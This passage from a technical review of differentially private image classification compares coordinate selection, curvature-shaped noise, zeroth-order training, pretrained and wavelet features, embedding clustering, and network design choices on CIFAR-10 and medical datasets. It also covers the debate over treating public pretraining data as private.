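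The scores come from gradients that already contain noise, so the selection is post-processing, but the warm-up uses part of the privacy budget. On CIFAR-10 at ε = 3, accuracy was highest when the warm-up received 30% of both the budget and the passes through the data. With 20% of each, accuracy was about 2 points lower.

The scores are only estimates, so the algorithm can rank two coordinates in the wrong order. If their true squared gradients are P and Q, with P the larger, and the warm-up has T₁ steps, the probability of this is at most

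$$\frac{4v^2\,(v^2+P+Q)}{T_1\,(P-Q)^2}.$$

In the WRN-16-4 example, a typical coordinate in the best 10% has a gradient of about 0.0005, compared with noise of 0.0007. After 750 warm-up steps, the chance of ranking it below a typical weak coordinate is at most 3%. If the whole gradient were a third as long, the bound would exceed 100% and be uninformative. The calculation assumes that the gradient stays the same throughout the warm-up.

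To test whether the scores help, Zhang and Xie also ran TP-Rand, which has the same two phases but picks coordinates at random. The table gives accuracy on CIFAR-10, with all networks trained from scratch.

| ε | DP-SGD | TP-Rand | TP-TopK |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 55.2% | 63.2% | 64.4% |
| 3 | 60.8% | 69.7% | 71.1% |
| 8 | 68.5% | 72.3% | 72.8% |

TP-TopK beats DP-SGD by 4 to 10 points, but choosing coordinates at random accounts for most of that gain. The learned scores add at most 1.4 points, and at most 0.3 on MNIST and Fashion-MNIST, a similar dataset of clothing pictures.

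Reduced noise doesn't easily explain why random selection works. In Zhang and Xie's bound for the main phase, the relevant dimension is k, the number of chosen coordinates, divided by the share of the squared gradient they capture. For a random choice, this equals the full dimension d, the same as for DP-SGD. In another test at ε = 8, TP-Rand reached 72.4% accuracy when training 80% of the weights, which shortens the noise vector by only 11%, and 71.9% when training 20%.

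A weak baseline seems the more likely explanation. At ε = 8, De and colleagues reached 79.5% with carefully tuned DP-SGD. At ε = 1, however, both TP-TopK and TP-Rand beat De and colleagues' networks and the ScatterNet, so the results at strong privacy are worth repeating with a better-tuned DP-SGD. The scores Zhang and Xie list for Zhu and Blaschko's method are exactly the TP-Rand scores, so that comparison adds no independent evidence.

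The important coordinates could also change after the warm-up, when TP-TopK can no longer switch to new ones. A variant that chose new coordinates on every pass through the data was slightly less accurate on CIFAR-10, with 63.5% accuracy at ε = 1 and 69.3% at ε = 3. So these changes were probably not a serious problem here, or the new scores were too noisy to detect them.

Zhang and Xie also trained networks at ε = 8 to detect diabetic damage in the EyePACS retinal photographs. Sensitivity is the share of damaged eyes the network identifies as damaged, and specificity is the share of healthy eyes it identifies as healthy.

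| Method | AUC | Sensitivity | Specificity |
|---|---|---|---|
| DP-SGD | 61.4 | 4% | 98.6% |
| TP-Rand | 66.8 | 46% | 75.6% |
| TP-TopK | 68.2 | 52% | 74.2% |
| Without privacy | 71.3 | 61% | 65.8% |

DP-SGD missed nearly all the damaged eyes, which would make it useless for screening. The jump in sensitivity exaggerates the improvement, though, because every method used the same fixed cutoff. With a lower cutoff, DP-SGD would have caught more damaged eyes but also raised more false alarms. AUC, which doesn't depend on the cutoff, rose by 6.8 points, and the random choice again accounted for most of the gain. The non-private network was also weak, with an AUC of 71.3, less than halfway between guessing (50) and a perfect ranking (100).

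### Choosing coordinates after adding noise

DP-MicroAdam, the method behind Hudişteanu and colleagues' ImageNet result, selects coordinates after adding noise. Like DP-SGD, it clips the whole gradient and adds noise to all d coordinates. It then adds a remainder stored from earlier steps to the noisy gradient and selects roughly the 1% of coordinates with the largest values. It compresses the unselected values and stores them as the new remainder. Finally, it uses only the values selected in recent steps to update the weights with Adam, a standard optimizer that adjusts the step size for each weight.

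Keeping only the largest noisy coordinates removes less noise than the small share kept would imply, because noise alone can make a coordinate one of the largest. If the values were pure noise, the largest 1% of coordinates would contain 8.5% of the vector's squared length, compared with 1% for coordinates chosen in advance. Storing the unselected values and adding them back in later steps also brings back their noise. The delay can still help, because over many steps the stored noise partly cancels while a small, steady gradient builds up until the algorithm selects it.

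Zhou and colleagues also project after adding noise, but their directions don't depend on that noise, so they end up with as little noise as if they had added it only within the k directions. However, they can't clip after the projection, when the gradients are shorter and a lower threshold would be enough.

Hudişteanu and colleagues prove that DP-MicroAdam's error falls as 1/√T over T steps if the noise per step is fixed. But the constants in the bound grow roughly as d² when the number of weights, d, is large, so the proof doesn't show that selecting coordinates avoids the growth in error with dimension. On CIFAR-10, the method performed about as well as DP-SGD.

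DP-MicroAdam did better at fine-tuning. Hudişteanu and colleagues used DeiT image classifiers pretrained on ImageNet to compare it with bias-only training and with SPARTA, which uses private gradients to choose a small set of weights to train. The table gives accuracy on CIFAR-100 at ε = 8.

| Network | Biases only | SPARTA | DP-MicroAdam | Without privacy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeiT-Tiny | 69.8% | 70.5% | 71.7% | 84.9% |
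| DeiT-Small | 75.4% | 76.7% | 78.8% | 88.2% |
| DeiT-Base | 78.5% | 80.4% | 83.6% | 90.5% |

DP-MicroAdam adds noise to every weight, yet it is the most accurate of the three methods, and its lead over bias-only training grows with the size of the network. If the number of noisy coordinates determined accuracy, that lead should shrink or reverse. Being able to change any weight seems to have helped more here than adding noise to fewer coordinates, although the optimizers also differ. On CIFAR-10, which is easier, the three methods were within 2 points of each other, and SPARTA was the most accurate on the smallest network.

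### Noise shaped by curvature

Noise does most harm in directions where the loss curves steeply. DP-NGD, the method of Li and colleagues, keeps all d coordinates but moves noise from steep directions to flat ones. It first estimates a curvature matrix F from 500 public images, using an approximation that needs only two small matrices per layer. At each step it

1. multiplies each private gradient by F^(−1/2), which shrinks the steep directions relative to the flat ones;
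2. clips the result and adds equal noise in every direction;
3. multiplies by F^(−1/2) again and updates the weights.

In a direction with curvature λ, the noise in the final update has variance proportional to 1/λ. The gradient ends up multiplied by 1/λ, so the network also moves faster along flat directions and needs fewer steps, which allows a smaller σ for a fixed ε.

Flat directions can now receive very large noise. The harm from noise in each direction is proportional to the curvature, λ, times the noise variance, 1/λ. This product is 1 in every direction, so the total harm would again be proportional to the number of weights. DP-NGD avoids this by treating every curvature below a certain floor as equal to the floor, so noise in directions much flatter than the floor does little harm. When Li and colleagues removed the floor, training broke down within a few steps.

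The table compares DP-NGD with DP-SGD on WRN-16-4.

| ε | CIFAR-10, DP-SGD | CIFAR-10, DP-NGD | SVHN, DP-SGD | SVHN, DP-NGD |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 58.2% | 60.8% | 79.3% | 84.7% |
| 2 | 65.7% | 67.8% | 84.0% | 88.4% |
| 8 | 80.4% | 81.1% | 88.6% | 92.7% |

DP-NGD's gains on CIFAR-10 are modest, and at ε = 8 they are close to the variation between runs. On SVHN, the gains are 4 to 5 points. DP-NGD also needed far fewer steps on SVHN. It matched the best accuracy of DP-SGD with public pretraining after 340 steps instead of 3,400. Each step takes nearly three times as long, so the total time fell by less than the number of steps, from 12.8 hours to 3.8. On CIFAR-10, the total time was slightly longer.

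The public images came from CIFAR-100 and ImageNet, so they didn't need to resemble house numbers. Pretraining on the same 500 images raised DP-SGD's accuracy by at most about 1 point, which suggests that the improvement came from the curvature estimate. On UTKFace, 50 public images worked almost as well as 5,000. Li and colleagues didn't test medical scans, so it is less certain that everyday photographs would give a good estimate for them.

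Estimating curvature from the private images instead, using 20% of the privacy budget, reduced accuracy on CIFAR-10 at ε = 2 from 67.8% to 56.1%. Without any curvature estimate, accuracy was 65.9%.

### Noise on a single number

Zeroth-order training avoids computing gradients altogether. It picks a random direction u, moves the weights a small distance forwards and backwards along it, and measures how the loss of each example changes. Gong and Li give the private version of the estimate as

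$$\left(\frac1B\sum_i \mathrm{clip}_C\!\left(\frac{\ell_i(\theta+\lambda u)-\ell_i(\theta-\lambda u)}{2\lambda}\right)+\frac zB\right)u ,$$

where ℓᵢ is the loss on example i, λ is the small distance and z is a single normal number with standard deviation σC. Because u doesn't depend on the data, only the number in front of it needs noise, however many weights the network has.

The random direction u makes the estimate's error depend on the dimension again. If u has length √d, the estimate equals the true gradient on average, but a single estimate is about √d times as long as the gradient and almost perpendicular to it. For WRN-16-4, √d is about 1,660, whereas the noise that DP-SGD adds in the earlier example is only four times as long as the gradient. Zeroth-order training therefore has to take very small steps, unless the loss is nearly flat in most directions.

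Gong and Li compared DPZero, a method of this kind, with DP-SGD on CIFAR-10, using a ResNet-18 without batch normalization. DPZero reached 47.0% at ε = 0.1, 48.1% at ε = 3 and 49.0% without privacy. DP-SGD reached 46.7% and 54.5% at the same two values of ε, and ordinary SGD reached 86.3%. Privacy therefore lowered DPZero's accuracy by at most 2 points, but even without privacy DPZero was 37 points behind ordinary SGD. Their training setup included a short warm start on public images. If DPZero also had this start, its nearly constant accuracy may mean that it learned little afterwards. DPZero does better on a pretrained language model, where it reached 62.6% on MNLI at ε = 3, compared with 72.0% for DP-SGD.

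Gong and Li's PAZO methods use gradients from public data to improve the choice of direction. One variant averages the public gradient with the zeroth-order estimate. Another picks random directions only among combinations of a few public gradients, and a third tries several public gradients and uses the one that gives the lowest noisy loss on the private data. For tests on CIFAR-10, they treated 4% of the training images as public. The averaging variant reached 70.9% accuracy at ε = 0.1, compared with 64.8% for the best gradient-based method with the same public data. At ε = 2, the gradient-based method did better, reaching 73.0% compared with 71.2%.

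Training on the public images alone gave 66.1% accuracy, so the private images added only about 5 points. These results come from a single random seed and depend on how closely the public data match the private data. When Gong and Li made the public classes much more uneven and left one out, the averaging variant's accuracy fell from 71.3% to 66.7% at ε = 1.

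## Features that do not have to be learned from private images

A classifier also has fewer weights to train with noise if it doesn't learn its features from the private images. The hospital can pass each scan through a fixed function, such as a set of filters or a network pretrained on public photographs, and then train a small classifier on the output with DP-SGD. Using the function leaves ε unchanged because it doesn't depend on the private scans and processes each one separately.

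### Two benefits of a fixed feature extractor

One benefit is a shorter noise vector. A linear probe has one weight for each combination of feature and class, plus a constant per class. With 2,048 features and ten classes, that makes 2,048 × 10 + 10 = 20,490 weights. At equal σ, C and B, the noise is shorter than in a network of 9 million weights by a factor of

$$\sqrt{\frac{9{,}000{,}000}{20{,}490}}\approx 21 .$$

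In the earlier example with σ = 3, C = 1 and B = 4,096, the length of the noise falls from 2.2 to 0.10. By the bound from optimisation theory, a gradient of length 0.3 then makes 89% of the progress it would make without noise, compared with 2% for the large network. The reduction in noise is smaller when there are many classes. For ImageNet's 1,000 classes, a probe on 2,048 features has 2.05 million weights, about three quarters as many as the entire WRN-16-4 network for CIFAR-10.

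Good features also make the task easier. They already place images of the same class close together, so the classifier can learn in fewer and smaller steps. This suits DP-SGD, whose best learning rate in Tramèr and Boneh's experiments was about a tenth of the best rate without noise. Mokhtari and colleagues point out that the convex loss of a linear probe also allows other private algorithms, such as those that add a random term to the loss.

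A fixed extractor can't adapt to the private images. If it discards a detail that matters for the diagnosis, no classifier trained on its output can recover that detail, even if it is trained without differential privacy.

### Fixed wavelet filters

ScatterNets use no public data because their filters are wavelets, small wave-like patterns that respond to edges and stripes of a certain width and direction. The ScatterNet that Tramèr and Boneh used applies wavelets of two sizes at eight angles to each colour channel and keeps the strength of the responses. It then filters some of these responses a second time and averages everything over small areas, which makes the features insensitive to small shifts of the image.

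Each colour channel gives 81 maps: one blurred copy, 16 from the first round of filtering and 64 from the second. The three channels together give the 243 values per block of 4×4 pixels. These features make the data about five times larger, so their advantage can't come from a smaller input.

The features also need normalization. A linear classifier trained for 20 passes through CIFAR-10 without privacy reached 58.0% accuracy on the raw features. Normalizing groups of maps within each image, which uses none of the privacy budget, raised this to 67.8%. Normalizing each map by its mean and variance over the whole training set raised it to 70.7%. These means and variances depend on the private images, so they need noise, but there are only two numbers per map, so they use little of the privacy budget.

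On Fashion-MNIST, the linear classifier reached 89.5% accuracy at ε = 2.7, compared with 86.1% for the best earlier convolutional network at that ε. On CIFAR-10, it needed ε = 2.6 to match the 66.2% that the best earlier network reached at ε = 7.53. It was also much easier to tune. At ε = 3, the worst training settings that Tramèr and Boneh tried for the linear classifier gave 59.5% on CIFAR-10, while the best settings for a convolutional network trained on pixels gave 59.2%. Easier tuning helps a hospital because every trial run on private data uses some privacy budget.

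### Features from images made by random processes

In *Differentially Private Image Classification by Learning Priors from Random Processes*, Tang, Panda and colleagues (2023) trained a feature extractor on artificial images that show no real objects, instead of designing filters by hand. Most came from an image generator with random, untrained weights and look like abstract textures. The method, DP-RandP, has three phases.

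1. Train a network without privacy on the artificial images, so that it gives similar features to altered copies of the same image. This teaches it to ignore changes such as cropping, and it needs no labels.
2. Keep the network fixed and train a linear classifier on its features of the private images, using DP-SGD and a small part of the privacy budget.
3. Train all the weights with DP-SGD, using the rest of the budget.

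The first phase causes no privacy loss because the artificial images don't depend on the private data. Tang and colleagues attribute this to how different the images are from real ones, but images from a generator trained on a hospital's private scans would leak information even if they looked like noise.

With WRN-16-4, DP-RandP reached 72.3% accuracy on CIFAR-10 at ε = 1 and 85.3% at ε = 8. These are 15.5 and 5.8 points higher than De and colleagues achieved with the same network and mostly the same training settings, but random initial weights. The better starting point raised accuracy by only 2.7 points without noise, but by 12.5 points with the noise needed for ε = 1.

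Both private phases contribute to accuracy. Without the second phase, accuracy fell to 69.0% at ε = 1 and 84.5% at ε = 8. Tang and colleagues suspect that a randomly initialized output layer causes the noisy updates to damage the pretrained features. Without the third phase, accuracy could not exceed 74.1% even with no noise. The linear classifier alone still did well under very strong privacy, reaching 57.1% at ε = 0.1. At ε = 3, replacing ScatterNet features with the learned ones improved a linear classifier by only about 2 points. Most of DP-RandP's lead over ScatterNets therefore comes from adapting all the weights to the private images, despite the extra noise.

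At ε = 8, DP-RandP also raised accuracy on CIFAR-100 from 44.2% to 55.0%. On DermaMNIST, a set of small skin-lesion images, accuracy rose by only 2 to 3 percentage points.

For ImageNet, Tang and colleagues trained only a linear classifier, on features from a vision transformer (a network that processes an image as a sequence of patches). The transformer had learned from images drawn by short graphics programs. A plain linear classifier reached about 33% accuracy at ε = 8. Adding features from earlier layers and normalizing them raised this to 39.4%, just above the 39.2% that Sander and colleagues had reached by training a whole network. At ε = 1, Tang and colleagues' method reached 26.5%. Their training took about five hours on one graphics processor, compared with four days on 32 processors for Sander and colleagues.

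### Pretraining on photographs

Features learned from real photographs are much better. *Advancing Differential Privacy*, a 2023 survey, notes that these public images don't need labels and may come from a different distribution than the private ones.

De and colleagues pretrained their WRN-28-10 on ImageNet images reduced to 32×32 pixels. On CIFAR-100 at ε = 1, a linear probe on this network did better than training all the weights, but on CIFAR-10 it did not. From ε = 2 upwards, training all the weights was better on both datasets, and at ε = 8 it led by 2.4 points on CIFAR-10 and 4.2 on CIFAR-100. As with DP-RandP, fixed features work best when the noise is large, and adapting them becomes worthwhile with a larger privacy budget.

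A better pretrained network usually gives a better private classifier. WRN-28-10 was 5 points more accurate than WRN-40-4 on the reduced ImageNet images, and still 1 point more accurate after private training on CIFAR-10 at ε = 8.

For private training on ImageNet itself, De and colleagues pretrained on JFT-4B, Google's internal collection of 4 billion labelled images, and then trained only the final layer. Because the features never changed, the team could compute them once and store them, which made batches of 262,144 images practical. With that batch size and the σ of 9.1 used in one run, the noise for a final layer with 2.05 million weights has length 0.05. Their best network reached 77.6% accuracy at ε = 0.1 and 84.4% at ε = 1. At ε = 8, it was less than 2 points below the 88.5% it reached when fine-tuned without privacy. Berrada and colleagues later reached 86.8% at ε = 1 and 88.5%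 at ε = 8 with a network of 947 million weights.

### Models trained on web images and captions

OpenAI trained CLIP on 400 million captioned web images to convert an image and its caption into similar lists of numbers, called embeddings. CLIP can classify an image without further training by comparing the image's embedding with those of captions that name each class. This is called zero-shot classification, and it uses none of the private training images, so ε is 0. CLIP reaches 96.2% zero-shot accuracy on CIFAR-10, and another model of this kind reaches 85.7% on ImageNet.

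Mokhtari and colleagues report an even higher zero-shot accuracy for CIFAR-10, 99.75%, but this figure is probably AUC. As an accuracy, it would exceed the best published result without privacy, about 99.5%. Their tables for private classifiers on CLIP features also list pairs such as 99.75 and 94.57, where the second number is consistent with other accuracies for such features. Their CIFAR-10 results for ScatterNets, such as 68.3% at ε = 3, are accuracies, and so is the 94.7% they quote for a pretrained Wide ResNet at ε = 1.

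Embeddings also make it possible to avoid DP-SGD. Zhou, Zhou and colleagues (2025), in *Private Training & Data Generation by Clustering Embeddings*, summarise the private embeddings with a few noisy statistics and train on artificial embeddings instead. For each class, their method

1. converts every image into an embedding of 768 numbers with a version of CLIP;
2. finds the centres of k clusters of embeddings with a private clustering algorithm;
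3. computes a noisy count, mean and variance for each cluster;
4. draws artificial embeddings from normal distributions with these means and variances.

An ordinary two-layer network then trains on the artificial embeddings without further noise, as often as needed.

The dimension still matters in this method. Fully describing a cluster's shape takes the covariance of every pair of coordinates, which is 295,296 numbers for a 768-dimensional embedding. Zhou and colleagues got the best results by keeping only the 768 variances. They don't explain why, but with equal noise on each number, the noise vector for the variances is about 20 times shorter than for the full set. Their proof that the method recovers the clusters also requires more images as the embedding dimension grows, and it assumes that the clusters are well separated.

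The method reached 96.6% accuracy on CIFAR-10 at ε = 1 and 97.0% at ε = 8, slightly above De and colleagues' results with ImageNet features. This is weak evidence for clustering itself, because CLIP learned from far more images than ImageNet contains. CLIP's zero-shot accuracy is 96.2%, so the private images seem to have added less than 1 point. Panda and colleagues reached 99.0% at ε = 1 with a stronger network pretrained on ImageNet. Tang and colleagues had already listed that result when Zhou and colleagues called their own the best so far on CIFAR-10.

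The table collects the CIFAR-10 accuracies, in rough order of how much public data the features need.

| Source of features | Private training | ε = 1 | ε = 8 |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | All weights of WRN-16-4 (De and colleagues) | 56.8% | 79.5% |
| Fixed wavelets | Small convolutional network (Tramèr and Boneh) | 60.3% | – |
| Random-process images | Linear classifier, then all weights (Tang and colleagues) | 72.3% | 85.3% |
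| ImageNet | All weights of WRN-28-10 (De and colleagues) | 94.8% | 96.6% |
| Web images and captions | Noisy clusters of embeddings (Zhou and colleagues) | 96.6% | 97.0% |

At ε = 1, moving from artificial images to photographs gives by far the largest gain in accuracy. Part of that gain comes from the larger network, but ImageNet's classes also include all ten CIFAR-10 classes.

### Pretrained features on medical images

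Medical scans are a harder test because they look less like the public images. The table gives the AUC that Mokhtari and colleagues measured on CheXpert's chest X-rays and EyePACS's retinal photographs. The first row repeats the linear ScatterNet classifier's result for comparison. LAION-2B is an open collection of about two billion web images with captions.

| Public data | Trained part | CheXpert, ε = 1 | CheXpert, ε = 8 | CheXpert, no privacy | EyePACS, ε = 1 | EyePACS, ε = 8 | EyePACS, no privacy |
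|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (ScatterNet) | Linear classifier | 77.4 | 78.3 | 78.9 | 59.8 | 62.5 | 69.7 |
| ImageNet | Linear classifier | 75.0 | 75.5 | 75.9 | 67.7 | 69.1 | 73.2 |
| ImageNet | All weights | 78.5 | 82.6 | 87.6 | 69.3 | 80.8 | 83.6 |
| OpenAI's web images | Linear classifier | 75.0 | 76.9 | 76.9 | 63.9 | 66.6 | 69.9 |
| LAION-2B | Linear classifier | 77.3 | 80.4 | 80.5 | 63.4 | 69.0 | 69.9 |
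| LAION-2B | Two-layer network | 80.6 | 82.3 | 82.3 | 65.5 | 72.3 | 73.4 |

Linear classifiers on CheXpert at ε = 1 score higher with the fixed wavelets than with any pretrained features, but the lead over the LAION-2B features is only 0.15 points, no more than the variation between runs. The LAION-2B figure may also be a copying error, since the original table gives the same mean and standard deviation for a different model. At ε = 3, the LAION-2B features score 1.4 points higher than the wavelets.

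On EyePACS, a dataset of retinal photographs, the best results came from ImageNet pretraining followed by private training of all the weights. A linear probe on the same network has only 3,205 weights, so its noise vector is about 107 times shorter at equal settings. But the probe scored 1.6 points lower at ε = 1 and 11.7 points lower at ε = 8. The task apparently requires features that ImageNet pretraining alone doesn't provide.

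The ScatterNet seems to do worse on EyePACS because it has so many features, which give its linear classifier 3.8 million weights. Mokhtari and colleagues also tested 2,048 features learned from random-process images. A linear classifier on these features needs only 10,245 weights, so its noise vector is 19 times shorter. On EyePACS at ε = 1, it lost 6.2 points to privacy, compared with 9.9 for the ScatterNet, and had the higher AUC. On the larger CheXpert dataset, both lost little and the ScatterNet was slightly ahead.

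Better training settings would change some of these rankings. Normalizing the LAION-2B features raised the linear classifier's AUC on EyePACS at ε = 3 from 66.5 to 72.0, above the table's 69.9 without privacy. On CheXpert at ε = 3, normalization, larger batches and other improvements brought the same classifier to 82.0, about level with the improved ScatterNet model's 82.2, so features learned from two billion public images had no clear advantage over fixed wavelets there. On EyePACS, the best ScatterNet model was still about 6 points behind the best model with LAION-2B features.

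Pretraining can also work much better on X-rays than it did in the table. Berrada and colleagues pretrained a network of 72 million weights on ImageNet-21K, a larger version of ImageNet with 14 million photographs, and fine-tuned it on CheXpert. It reached an AUC of 86.3 at ε = 1 and 89.2 at ε = 8, compared with 90.0 without privacy. The network in the table was pretrained on fewer photographs, all reduced to 32×32 pixels, which may explain much of the difference.

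Zhou and colleagues used noisy clusters to reach 93.1% accuracy at ε = 10 on CAMELYON17, a set of tissue images for detecting breast cancer that has spread. The best earlier private result was 91.1%, and the best result without privacy was 95.7%.

### The dispute over public data

The ε values for pretrained models cover only the images used in private training. In *Position*, Tramèr, Kamath and Carlini (2022) object to calling such models private, because the people in the pretraining data have no protection. Web data can be sensitive even though anyone can download it. People post photographs for one purpose without agreeing to others, and some pictures, such as those from poorly secured surveillance cameras, reach the web without the knowledge of the people in them. ImageNet includes pictures of children and nudity.

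The language model GPT-2, for example, memorised the phone number of a real person, who had included it in a document for the government. A company could fine-tune GPT-2 on its customers' messages at ε = 0.1 and advertise the result as private, yet the model could still output the number. The company's guarantee would be correct, but it would cover only the customers' messages, not the data GPT-2 was originally trained on.

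Tramèr and colleagues argue that training on data that has already been published can still do harm, because a model can spread personal details much further, just as someone who collects scattered facts about a person and posts them together does new harm. They also doubt that it would help for companies to explain what the guarantee covers, because people already find differential privacy hard to understand even without having to distinguish two classes of data.

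This objection mainly affects what the hospital can claim. If the pretrained network is already public, releasing an X-ray classifier based on it probably reveals little more about the people in the web photographs. But the hospital should say that the guarantee given by ε covers only its patients. The objection is stronger for a network pretrained on unpublished data such as JFT-4B, because releasing the network could expose people for the first time.

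Tramèr and colleagues also argue that the usual benchmarks exaggerate the value of pretraining. A network pretrained on ImageNet has already learned to recognise cats and aeroplanes, so private training on CIFAR-10 mostly adapts it to small images. In the experiments with JFT-4B, the "private" ImageNet photographs were easier for outsiders to obtain than the "public" ones. De and colleagues removed near-duplicates of ImageNet pictures from JFT, but the two collections still contain similar kinds of pictures. Better results on these benchmarks may therefore come from better pretraining rather than better private learning.

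Sensitive data may have no such public counterpart. In zero-shot tests on PCam, a two-class set of medical images, a large web-trained model reached only 59.6% accuracy, not far above guessing. Mokhtari and colleagues, who include two of the position paper's authors, found the same with LAION-2B, with a zero-shot AUC of 59.1 on CheXpert and 50.7 on EyePACS. If the 99.75 for CIFAR-10 is also an AUC, it is directly comparable and far higher.

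Features can still be useful when zero-shot results are poor, as the CAMELYON17 result illustrates. Berrada and colleagues' X-ray classifier is the strongest reply to the objection about benchmarks, because it was pretrained on photographs of everyday objects. In a later version of their paper, Tramèr and colleagues accept it as evidence that pretraining can help with specialised images. They add that the evidence covers only a few pairs of datasets and includes no comparison with private training from scratch, so it can't show how much the photographs helped.

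Mokhtari and colleagues' results provide such a comparison for a different network, a Wide ResNet. The table shows how many AUC points ImageNet pretraining added when they trained all the network's weights.

| Dataset | ε = 1 | ε = 8 | Without privacy |
|---|---|---|---|
| CheXpert | 1.6 | 3.9 | 0.3 |
| EyePACS | 13.9 | 23.1 | 21.6 |

On CheXpert, pretraining helps mainly when training is private, which supports the idea that it makes up for some of the harm from noise. On EyePACS, it helps about as much without privacy as at ε = 8, probably mostly because there are too few retinal photographs to learn good features from. The benefit grows with ε on both datasets, perhaps because a larger privacy budget lets the network adapt its features further.

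A third objection is that the best pretrained networks are often too large for a phone, so users may have to send their images to a company's servers. Tramèr and colleagues note that this reduces the privacy of users in order to protect the people in the training set. This objection matters less for a hospital, because a network with 250 million weights takes up only about 1 GB of memory and can run on the hospital's own computers.

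## Network designs and training settings that withstand the noise

A hospital that trains a whole network, whether from random weights or from a pretrained start, adds noise to every coordinate of the gradient. It can still make each step more useful. If g is the length of the averaged clipped gradient, the signal-to-noise ratio of a step is

$$\frac{g}{\sigma C\sqrt d/B}=\frac{g}{C}\cdot\frac{B}{\sigma}\cdot\frac{1}{\sqrt d}.$$

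Large batches raise B/σ, and networks with fewer weights raise 1/√d. Normalization, bounded activations and repeated augmentation mainly raise g/C, either by making the gradients of different images more closely aligned or by reducing how much of them clipping removes. Most experiments measure accuracy rather than g, so which factor a method raises is partly inferred from how the method works.

### Normalization within one image

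Deep networks train badly unless the size of the values stays steady from layer to layer. Batch normalization keeps it steady by subtracting each channel's average over the batch and dividing by its standard deviation, so each image affects the gradients of all the others in the batch. Clipping still limits each gradient to length C, but removing one image from a batch of 4,096 could change each of the other 4,095 gradients by up to 2C. The sensitivity of the sum could then be 8,191C instead of C, and the noise would have to grow by the same factor.

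Group normalization avoids this by splitting each image's channels into groups and normalizing the values within each group, separately for each image. No image then affects another's gradient, so the sensitivity is C again. De and colleagues used 16 groups, so a layer with 64 channels has four channels per group.

They also standardized the weights. For a filter with n weights w, the network uses

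$$\hat w=\frac{w-\mathrm{mean}(w)}{\mathrm{std}(w)\,\sqrt n}$$

in place of w. The standardized filter always has length 1 and its weights add up to zero. Noise that accumulates in w can still turn the filter in a wrong direction, but it can't inflate the filter's outputs.

The position of the normalization also affects accuracy. Networks usually normalize before the activation function, the simple nonlinear function that each unit applies to its input. Sander, Stock and Sablayrolles (2022), in *TAN Without a Burn*, normalized after it and got clearly higher accuracy with WRN-16-4 on CIFAR-10. When they normalized before it, training on altered copies of the images gave no benefit.

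### Bounded activations

The most common activation function, ReLU, outputs zero for a negative input and the input itself for a positive one, so its output has no upper limit. This affects the gradient directly. If h is the list of values that reach the final layer, p the predicted class probabilities and y the correct answer (1 for the true class, 0 for the rest), the gradient for the final layer's weights has length

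$$\lVert p-y\rVert\,\lVert h\rVert\le\sqrt2\,\lVert h\rVert .$$

Papernot, Thakurta and colleagues (2020), in *Tempered Sigmoid Activations for Deep Learning with Differential Privacy*, found that the first layer's activations on MNIST grew about three times as large under DP-SGD as in ordinary training. Larger activations produce longer gradients, so clipping shrinks them more. Raising the clipping threshold C would reduce this loss but add more noise.

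Their remedy is an activation function with a limited range,

$$\phi(x)=\frac{s}{1+e^{-Tx}}-o ,$$

where s sets the range, T the steepness and o the offset. With s = T = 2 and o = 1, this is the hyperbolic tangent (tanh), which stays between −1 and 1. Their MNIST network has 32 values entering the final layer, so with tanh ‖h‖ is at most √32 and the gradient for that layer's weights can't be longer than 8. In the experiment, tanh brought the first layer's activations back to about their size in ordinary training.

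The table gives test accuracy after separate tuning of the ReLU and tanh networks.

| Dataset | ε | ReLU | Tanh | ReLU without privacy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 2.93 | 96.6% | 98.1% | 99.0% |
| Fashion-MNIST | 2.7 | 81.9% | 86.1% | 89.4% |
| CIFAR-10 | 7.53 | 61.6% | 66.2% | 76.6% |

On CIFAR-10, changing only the activation function gave 63.8% accuracy, and the rest of the gain came from tuning. Bounded activations are probably less important in a network with group normalization, which also limits how large the activations get. Wide ResNets normally use ReLU, and De and colleagues' networks were much more accurate on CIFAR-10 than these networks.

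### Large batches

A larger batch raises B, but also the σ needed for a fixed ε. Sander and colleagues give a simple approximation for how the two effects balance. With sampling rate q and T steps,

$$\varepsilon\approx\kappa^2+2\kappa\sqrt{\ln(1/\delta)},\qquad \kappa=\frac{q\sqrt T}{\sqrt2\,\sigma}.$$

For De and colleagues' WRN-16-4 run (q = 0.082, T = 2,468, σ = 3), κ is 0.96 and the formula gives ε ≈ 7.4, while their accountant gives 8. The formula depends on B and σ only through B/σ, so with ε and T fixed, a larger batch can't improve the signal-to-noise ratio where the formula holds.

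It holds only when σ is above about 2. Below that, ε rises steeply, which is why small batches do badly. A batch of 256 with the same B/σ as the WRN-16-4 run would need σ = 0.19, which gives practically no privacy. To return to ε = 8, the hospital would have to raise σ or take fewer steps, and either would make training less effective. Large batches let it keep a good B/σ with σ above 2.

The benefit then levels off. At ε = 8, De and colleagues' settings for a batch of 16,384 have a B/σ only 28% higher than their settings for 4,096, and part of that increase comes from taking fewer steps. The accuracy of WRN-16-4 still kept improving as the batch grew from 256 to 16,384. But above a certain batch size the best number of steps stopped falling, so each doubling of the batch doubled the computation. De and colleagues suggest a batch of about 2,048 on CIFAR-10 for anyone with limited computing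 power.

### Several copies of each image

Ordinary training often replaces each image with a randomly cropped or flipped copy. Under DP-SGD, De and colleagues found that one random copy per image lowered accuracy, probably because it makes the gradients more variable. Using K copies and clipping each one separately would let one image contribute up to KC to the sum. They instead average the gradients over the copies first and clip the average:

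$$\bar g_i=\mathrm{clip}_C\!\left(\frac1K\sum_{j=1}^{K}\nabla\ell(\theta;\,x_i^{(j)})\right),$$

where x_i^{(j)} is the jth copy of image i. The image still contributes at most C, so ε doesn't change.

An invented example shows why this raises g/C. Suppose each copy's gradient has a part of length 1 that all copies share and a perpendicular part of length 2 that varies at random. One copy's gradient is 2.24 long, so clipping it to C = 1 leaves 0.45 of the shared part. Averaging 16 copies shrinks the random part to about 0.5, so clipping leaves 0.89 of the shared part, about twice as much, while the noise stays the same.

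Sander and colleagues also found that, when training on ImageNet without augmentation, more and more images had gradients near zero as training went on, so they added little to the signal. With strong augmentation, gradient lengths stayed more even. But accuracy improved most with mild changes, such as small shifts and flips, rather than heavy colour distortion and blurring.

### Averaging the weights over time

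Noise makes the weights fluctuate from step to step. De and colleagues kept a running average of the weights and used it as the final model. The privacy accounting already assumes that an attacker can see the weights after every step, so averaging them is post-processing and causes no further privacy loss.

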